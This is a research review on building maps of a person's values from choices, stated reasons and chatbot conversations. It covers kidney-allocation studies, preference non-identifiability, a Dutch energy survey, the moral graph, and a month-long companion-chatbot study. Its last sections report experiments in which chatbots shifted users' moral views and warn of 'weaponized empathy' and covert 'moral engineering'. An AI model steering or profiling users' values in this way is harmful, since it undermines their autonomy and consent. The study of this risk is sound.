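Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether a patient has one child or two. Several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. In difficult cases, eight people decided by a single feature, often after dismissing others as irrelevant or too similar.

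Three choices per person are too few to test whether participants consistently followed the rules they described. Some participants also confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the variety of rules people find natural than of how often they use each one.

### How a rule-follower can look inconsistent

Suppose the respondent always prefers a patient who has any dependents to one who has none. If both patients have dependents, or neither does, she picks the one who would gain more years of life. She makes three choices:

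1. Between two patients who differ only in years gained, she picks the one who would gain more. Her weight for years of life must therefore be positive.
2. She picks a patient with one dependent who would gain 10 years over a patient with none who would gain 14. One dependent must therefore be worth more than four years.
3. She picks a patient with one dependent who would gain 14 years over a patient with three who would gain 10. Two dependents must therefore be worth less than four years, and one dependent less than two.

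No weights can satisfy all three conditions, so an additive model has to treat at least one choice as an error, even though she followed her rule perfectly. The problem disappears if the analyst replaces the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature.

A person may also follow a veto rule, such as never giving a kidney to a patient with a violent criminal record when the other patient has none. A model can represent this rule with a very large negative weight, but the data cannot determine its exact size, because any weight large enough to outweigh everything else fits equally well. The software may report an arbitrary number, and the map would then show a trade-off that the person refuses to make.

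Rules that people apply in order can produce real cycles. One participant in the interviews looked first at years of life and turned to dependents "only if the first factor is close". Suppose "close" means less than five years apart, and consider three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close, so this participant would pick B because of the dependent. B and C are also close, so they would pick C over B. But A and C are eight years apart, and they would pick A over C. These choices form a cycle even though the participant follows the same rule each time without error, and asking the same questions again would produce the same cycle. A detector should therefore look for a rule before it reports the cycle as noise, then show the person the cycle and ask whether they still endorse the rule.

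### Models that learn rules

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can learn some of these rules from choices. The model first learns how each person transforms each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving each additional unit less credit than the last. A transformation can also depend on another feature. The model then adds up the transformed values for each patient and compares the two totals, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

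The researchers tested it on the choices of 15 people from one earlier kidney experiment and 40 from another, and on five simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 per cent of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Simulated rule-followers |
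|---|---|---|---|
| Additive weights (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the two-stage model was hardly more accurate than simple weights. Many different rules agree about most random pairs, so an additive model can predict well without describing how someone decides. Its mistakes are probably concentrated in cases where the rules disagree, and those cases may matter most to the person.

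The two-stage model can still be more informative. In one participant's model, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The model predicted 78 per cent of this person's choices, compared with 76 per cent for additive weights, a difference too small to show that the person used those rules. An analyst could test the rules directly by asking about patients with one and three dependents, or by showing the person the rules.

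Cousins and colleagues' model still gives every patient a score, so it cannot reproduce the cycle among A, B and C, in which the importance of a difference depends on who the other patient is.

### Learned weights and self-reported weights

Another way to check a map of someone's values is to ask them how much each feature mattered. In the five-session kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished every session to score each feature's influence on a seven-point scale, rank all eight features and describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in models fitted to the participants' choices.

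The gap between the scores and the models was largest among people whose answers to repeated pairs were most stable, probably because they relied on few features but reported using more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers found no significant difference when they used the rankings or the written descriptions instead of the scores.

Part of the gap may come from the scale. The researchers ignored whether a score was for or against a patient, which left only the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. A participant who cared ten times as much about years of life as about drinking could report a ratio of at most three to one, unless she gave drinking a zero. People may also score a feature highly because they think it is relevant, even if a more important feature nearly always decides their choice. So a mismatch between learned and reported weights is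 a reason to ask more questions, but it does not by itself show that the person misunderstands her own values.

### Whether choices can separate values from mistakes

All of these models assume that people tend to choose what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no record of behaviour can justify this assumption. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out what she wants without also knowing how she turns her wants into actions, including any biases and mistakes. They call this process her "planner". Any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

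The kidney respondent's choices, for example, fit two interpretations. On the usual one, she values dependents at 0.8 and drinks at −0.3, and tends to pick the patient she thinks has the stronger claim. A rival interpretation reverses the signs of both weights and assumes she tends to pick the patient she thinks has the weaker claim. Patient A has a 60 per cent chance of being picked under both interpretations, and the probabilities also match for every other pair, so further choices of this kind could not show which interpretation is right.

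Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which both interpretations are believable. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated that his cards are probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are stronger. She would make the same choice in both cases, though her wants would be opposite.

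Simplicity is a poor guide to which explanation of a person's choices is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate an explanation. Reversing both a person's wants and her planner, the process that turns wants into choices, takes only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is almost as simple as the original. Another simple explanation is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. A realistic account would have to be longer because it would include details such as how much a loaded word changes her judgement.

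Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and empty explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a realistic account is more complicated, and support this with informal arguments, such as the fact that people disagree about which choices are rational. Even without the conjecture, simplicity could not rule out the reversed explanation. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to choose. Humans seem to share many of these assumptions, which is how they often agree about each other's motives.

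The problem hardly matters for predicting the respondent's next answer, because both interpretations predict the same answer. It becomes serious when someone uses the map to correct her mistakes. A program that used the reversed weights would give more kidneys to heavy drinkers and count this as helping her.

Few people would accept the reversed weights, but smaller ambiguities are more troublesome. Suppose every survey question calls drinkers "alcoholics". Her choices would be the same whether her weight of −0.3 reflected only her values, or −0.1 reflected her values and −0.2 her reaction to the word.

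### Adding assumptions, experiments and other data

One reply is to accept that some assumptions are necessary and study how much can be inferred from them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about someone who is still learning how to get what they want. An observer who assumes only that the person eventually learns to choose well can learn which option the person likes best in each situation, but generally nothing about how they rank the others. The observer can learn much more by assuming that the person chooses better options more often, according to a formula like the one in the Bradley-Terry model. But real people don't follow that formula exactly, and the extra information is less reliable the further they depart from it.

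Collecting more of the same data would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two sets of values lead to exactly the same records but call for different actions, any method that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The paper notes that this does not make it impossible to learn someone's preferences, since other information could distinguish the two sets.

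An experiment can sometimes supply that information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers may be able to identify preferences by changing people's environment and observing how they respond. It also describes earlier work showing that some predictions about new situations are reliable even when the preferences behind them remain uncertain.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that experiments can reveal one kind of bias that observation may miss. Their model concerns someone who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results. Suppose a donor supports a charity whose projects succeed half the time, but she mistakes a fifth of the failures for successes. She sees a success rate of 60 per cent, so she acts like a donor who judges results accurately and whose charity does succeed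 60 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only which charities they pick cannot tell the two donors apart.

People with confirmation bias discount bad news about something they already believe in. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect this by arranging a long enough run of failures. An accurate donor would lose confidence in the charity and switch, while a strongly biased one would probably stay. The test does not detect the bias of a donor who sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, because a run of failures looks the same to her as to an accurate donor.

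This result does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Biechy and colleagues assume they know how the person learns and chooses, apart from the possible bias. Deliberately giving people a run of bad results would be hard to justify in an interview about their values, and might change those values.

A gentler experiment for the kidney respondent would vary the wording. If her weight for drinking is −0.3 when the survey uses "alcoholic" and −0.1 when it uses a neutral phrase, the word accounts for the difference. Records of where she looked and how long she took could help show whether she noticed the drinking at all. Xing found that such data added information in a perceptual task, though judging patients is more complicated. None of this determines which weight represents her values. Someone still has to decide that the wording is morally irrelevant. Her own explanation would be useful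 evidence, but only if we assume she can report her reasons reasonably well.

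## Adding reasons and conversation to a value map

The kidney respondent might count drinking against a patient because she blames heavy drinkers for their illness or because she expects them to lose the new kidney too. Both reasons can produce the same weight, so the weight alone can't distinguish them, but they predict different choices if the facts change. If a new drug protected transplanted kidneys from alcohol, she would still have a reason to pass over drinkers only if she blamed them.

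In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix people's values with other influences, such as addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. A ranking also can't show connections between values, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Researchers even need some idea of the values involved to decide which choices to offer. To find out whether a person values integrity, they have to think of situations that test it, such as keeping a promise under pressure.

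### Points and written reasons in a Dutch energy survey

One way to learn people's reasons is to ask for them alongside each choice. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used data from a survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the market decide or leaving the matter to residents. Of these, 876 also explained at least one allocation, giving 3,229 written reasons in total.

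Four annotators labelled the values in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They linked a value to an option if at least 20 reasons across all participants mentioned that value in support of the option. Every participant therefore started with the same links, even if they saw the options differently.

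Suppose a participant gives 60 points to large-scale energy generation in a few places and 40 to letting the market decide. She supports the large-scale option because it spares the landscape, and the market because companies would cooperate. The survey-wide links connect large-scale generation to cost-effectiveness and nature, and the market to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation. The five methods rank her values as follows, with an equals sign for ties:

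| Method | How it works | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | Gives each value the points of every option linked to it | Cost-effectiveness, nature, leadership = cooperation, self-determination |
| Reasons only | Counts how many reasons mention each value | Nature = cooperation, then the other three tied |
| Reasons as tie-breakers | Starts from the choices and uses reasons only to separate tied values | Cost-effectiveness, nature, cooperation, leadership, self-determination |
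| Reasons before choices | If a reason leaves out a value that ranks above the one it mentions, removes the link between the omitted value and that option | Nature, leadership = cooperation, cost-effectiveness = self-determination |
| Reasons compared across options | If two reasons cite different values, and both values are linked to both options, keeps each value only where she cited it | Same as choices only |

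Liscio and colleagues also applied the last three methods in sequence. In this example, the combined method ranks nature first, cooperation second and leadership third, with the other two tied for last.

The methods let reasons override choices, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when you decide. Someone who values privacy, for example, considers how a proposal would affect her privacy. If she chose by weighing her values, they should appear in her explanation. But leaving a value out also affects the result. In the example, cost-effectiveness falls from first place to joint last only because the person didn't mention it, and she may have thought it too obvious to mention.

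### Whether the reasons improved the estimates

To test the methods, the researchers selected pairs of values that the methods had ranked differently. Two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and reasons and judged which value in each pair mattered more to the person. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method did. Using reasons alone worked almost as well as combining them with choices.

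This improves on the choices-only method, but that method was a weak baseline. The survey-wide links connect cost-effectiveness to all six options, so cost-effectiveness always received the full 100 points and the choices-only method ranked it first, or joint first, for everyone. A better method of inferring values from points might have made the improvement smaller.

The evaluators' judgements are also an uncertain standard. They agreed on only 45 per cent of the 269 pairs they both judged, when chance would have produced about 27 per cent. They had also read the written reasons, which gives methods that rely on reasons an advantage. No participant said whether any of the rankings was right.

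### Choosing whom to question

When a participant's points conflict with her reasons, the software may have misread the reasons, she may think an option serves different values from the ones the researchers linked to it, or she may have acted against her values. Asking her would help, but few people want to answer follow-up questions about a survey, so Liscio and colleagues looked for a way to choose the most useful people to ask.

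Their program ranked each person's values once from choices alone and once from reasons alone, then measured how far apart the rankings were. With five values, the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for opposite ones, and the average was 8. The program selected the 39 people with the largest distances, obtained the correct value labels for their reasons, retrained a language model on those labels, and repeated the process. The researchers simulated questioning people by looking up labels that annotators had already assigned, so nobody had a chance to reflect or change an answer.

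The strategy did not clearly beat choosing people at random or choosing the reasons for which the language model's labels were least certain. One problem was that it favoured people who had written very little. Someone who gives one short reason leaves most values tied in the reasons-only ranking, which puts it far from the choices-only ranking even if the two do not really conflict. A better strategy might ignore these ties and look for people who explicitly cite a value but seem to reject it when they assign points.

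### Whether stated reasons reveal values

Scheffler's idea supports using reasons only if people weigh their values before they choose. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt attributes moral choices to intuition instead of deliberation. They set this view aside because they want to support public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That aim is reasonable for a policy survey, since officials can respond to the reasons citizens give in public. The approach is less suitable for mapping one person's values, because she may have made up her explanation after choosing. Choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for answers they never chose.

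A stated reason is more useful if an interviewer treats it as a prediction. If the kidney respondent says she passed over a drinker because the transplant would fail, the interviewer can offer her a new pair in which both transplants would last equally long. If she still passes over the drinker, her reason was at best incomplete. If she now finds the two patients equally deserving, her answer supports the reason. The interviewer should mix such pairs with others, or the respondent may choose consistently only to support what she has said.

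### The moral graph

A conversation can help people whose written reasons are slogans or single words. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview people about their values and combined the results into what they call a moral graph. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

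The graph has three main parts:

- **Values cards.** Each card has a title, a short summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. "Honesty" can produce several cards. One person attends to the limits of her evidence, while another attends to whether her words feel true to herself.
- **Contexts.** A context is a short description of when a value applies, such as "when advising someone in distress".
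- **Links.** A link records that most of the participants who were asked thought one value wiser than another in a given context. "Wiser" means that someone who learns to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there, perhaps because the new value balances the old one with other concerns.

In the trial, 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. The others concerned a boy who refused to do his homework and the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked participants what they thought an AI should consider when answering. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had lived by that value.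 It then wrote a card, which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

To create the links, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. If some participants think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, both judgements raise D's score.

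The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle. Eighty-nine per cent of participants felt well represented. The same share thought their value's position was fair when they saw it between one others considered wiser and one others considered less wise. The researchers looked at 60 conversations in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers take this as evidence that the graph can identify expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only one example.

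The links are the least convincing part, because GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive story could sway people. A fairer test would show half of the participants a story in which someone changes from the second value to the first. If most of them approved of that change too, the link would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than participants' views about the two values.

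### Why a shared graph is not one person's map

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, which first reported the trial in October 2023, says the aim was a single AI model that would work for both Republicans and Democrats. A graph for that purpose should contain values that many people can endorse, but a map of the kidney respondent's values should describe her even if nobody else agrees.

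Suppose her card concerns personal responsibility, and most participants think a card about treating every patient without judgement is wiser. The link between the cards would show what the majority thinks of a fictional person who moved from one value to the other, but not whether she accepts the move or how many years of life she would give up for either value. A personal version of the graph would need her own judgement about every link, and probably weights.

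The two kinds of map also need to treat conflict differently. When two values conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues look for a third that balances them. About 4 per cent of the time, they could not find one and made no recommendation. This approach is sensible for a model that has to serve everyone. In a map of one person, an unresolved conflict may be among the most important things to show, because it predicts where her answers will vary and where she will regret either choice.

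The researchers planned to train a language model on a larger graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord proposed to release such a model, a dataset and a paper within four to six months, but the grant's final report says only that the money came from other sources. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists the larger graph and the model as funded work in progress. In June 2025 the institute proposed a different project, an economic system for a world with very advanced AI. Six months later, Edelman and colleagues described structured models of value in general as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The trial therefore shows that people can build such a graph and mostly approve of it, but not that it improves an AI model's behaviour.

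### A month of casual conversation

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to map people's values without asking about them. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend. Most participants were in their early twenties, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about work, friends, hobbies and worries.

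A language model then extracted topics from each person's messages and arranged them in a graph under six headings, including people, work and leisure. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages behind it. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate, and several noticed connections they had not seen while chatting. Others pointed out that it showed only what they had discussed. One said that someone who hears only about her job will get only a partial impression of her life.

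Participants also completed a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, which measures 19 values with three questions each. The language model answered the same 57 questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats. Its answers matched the person's exactly 30 per cent of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 64 per cent of the time. Two sets of random answers would match exactly 17 per cent of the time and be within one point 44 per cent of the time.

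Those averages overstate how well the model told people apart. The last column of the table corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Value | Answers within one point | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 51% | 0.07 |
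| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 |

The model's score for self-direction in thought was within a point of the questionnaire score three quarters of the time, but it did no better than chance after the correction. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a similar answer, because a program can then score well by guessing the same answer for everybody. The questionnaire may also be a poor standard for this value, since participants' answers to the three questions about it hardly correlated with one another.

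### Errors that the chats produced

The model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also treated values that people didn't mention as unimportant to them. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. In the Dutch survey, the method that lets reasons override choices makes a similar inference when it removes a value that someone did not mention.

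In other cases, the model gave too much weight to small details. One man rated himself 5 out of 6 for wanting wealth, but the model gave him a low score, partly because he had enjoyed a cheap kebab. The model also treated private feelings as concern about public image. One woman had told Day that she was embarrassed to exist, so the model gave her the maximum score for avoiding shame. She had given herself 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought.

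More conversation would fill some of the gaps but would not necessarily correct these misreadings. An interviewer could ask about values the person had not mentioned and mark them as unknown until she answered. The map would then show whether she does not care about tradition or has not yet discussed it.

The questionnaire was sometimes wrong too. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread some of the questions. Another thought she had habitually chosen answers near the middle of the scale because she was Korean. A mismatch between the model and the questionnaire doesn't show which is wrong.

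### How to check a map when people may accept a false one

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. This suggests that they found the experience convincing, including the model's explanations, but it is weak evidence that the portraits were accurate. The participant whose chats never mentioned national security seemed to accept the model's low score after reading its explanation, saying, "I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have dropped a view he held because the explanation was persuasive.

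Approval of a values card has the same weakness, even though 89 per cent of the moral graph's participants felt well represented. People can edit a card until they like it, and a flattering card may satisfy them as much as an accurate one.

Yun and colleagues had a language model answer five questions in four ways, two of them based on false values for comparison. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, without knowing how the model had produced it. On questions participants wrote themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8 out of 6, and those based on their questionnaire averaged 4.6. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.7, while those based on the opposite of their values averaged 2.3. Some people gave the random answers middling scores because the answers sounded pleasant or were general enough to fit almost anyone.

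The random portraits are a more useful comparison than the opposite ones, which participants found easy to spot. A harder test would include the portrait of another participant of similar age and background. If people could not tell it from their own, their approval would show only that the map described people like them. The portraits also have to share the same style. Yun and colleagues' ratings combined an answer's content and wording, so an answer could score well by copying a person's writing style while getting their values wrong.

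A map should also predict choices that its makers have not seen. A researcher could use the map to predict the kidney respondent's choices between 50 new pairs of patients, then compare its accuracy with two benchmarks. The first is the accuracy of a model of the average respondent, which the map has to beat to show that it captures anything personal. The second is how often she gives the same answer when asked the same question again, which limits how well any map can predict her choices. Accurate predictions would not show that she endorses the map, since she may regret the pattern in her choices.

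To learn whether she endorses the map, the researcher could ask her to describe her priorities before she sees it, then show it to her without an explanation. If she had consented to this kind of test, the researcher could also reverse one or two entries and tell her afterwards. If she accepted the reversed entries as readily as the others, her approval of the map would mean little. Yun and colleagues suggest the gentler safeguards of showing reasons against each conclusion as well as for it, stating how uncertain it is, and linking it to the messages it was based on. A more capable model would probably make fewer errors, but it might also write more persuasive explanations for those that remained.

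### Chatbots that change the values they discuss

A conversation that records a person's values may also change them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far chatbots can shift moral views. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one from overall consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

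In ten of the dilemmas, causing harm would produce the better overall result, so the two moral theories disagree. In the other ten, the benefits are too small to justify the harm, and both theories reject it. The researchers used the difference to calculate two scores for each person:

U = a − b

D = b / (1 − U)

Here a is the share of small-benefit dilemmas in which the person rejects the harm, and b is the same share for large-benefit dilemmas. U measures how strongly she responds to consequences, and D measures how strongly she rejects harm regardless of them. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten small-benefit dilemmas and five of ten large-benefit ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

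Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other score about the same. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers conclude that participants had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but the last session reused the 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some may have remembered their conclusions about those cases without changing how they would judge a new one.

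To test for effects beyond the dilemmas, a second experiment assigned 274 Americans to one of the chatbots or to a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Everyone then answered questions about 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. The rule-based chatbot again raised D, and people with a higher D were less willing to vote for the policies. In a statistical model that combined these two steps, the chatbot reduced support for all 11 policies. The consequence-based chatbot raised U but had no such effect on any policy.

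This is weaker evidence than the shift in moral scores because the experiment randomly assigned chatbots but not people's levels of D. People with a high D may differ in other ways, such as religious belief, that also affect how they vote. The statistical model cannot rule this out.

These chatbots took a side in every conversation, so the results do not show that a neutral interviewer would have as much influence. But an interviewer can favour a moral theory without meaning to, for example by asking more often about rules than about results. The chatbot that interviewed people for the moral graph also suggested wording for their values, and Day spent weeks acting as a friend. A map based on such conversations could partly reflect the chatbot's influence.

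This kind of influence is more dangerous when whoever runs the chatbot has their own interests. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone to steer them or extract information. Seventeen of their 20 participants worried about companies building profiles of people's values. The chats also revealed things about people who had not agreed to take part, such as one participant's mother and another's roommate. Lyu and colleagues raise a related concern about "moral engineering", in which the companies that choose a chatbot's principles may shape its users' principles without telling them.

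A good argument can help someone understand what she values, so a change during an interview is not always a distortion. To look for distortion, a researcher could record each kidney respondent's choices before any conversation, then randomly assign her to one of two interviewers with opposite leanings. Weeks later, each respondent would judge new pairs of patients alone. If respondents' maps depended heavily on which interviewer they had met, the conversations would be shaping the maps. Each respondent could then hear the other interviewer's arguments and decide whether she still endorsed any change in her choices.
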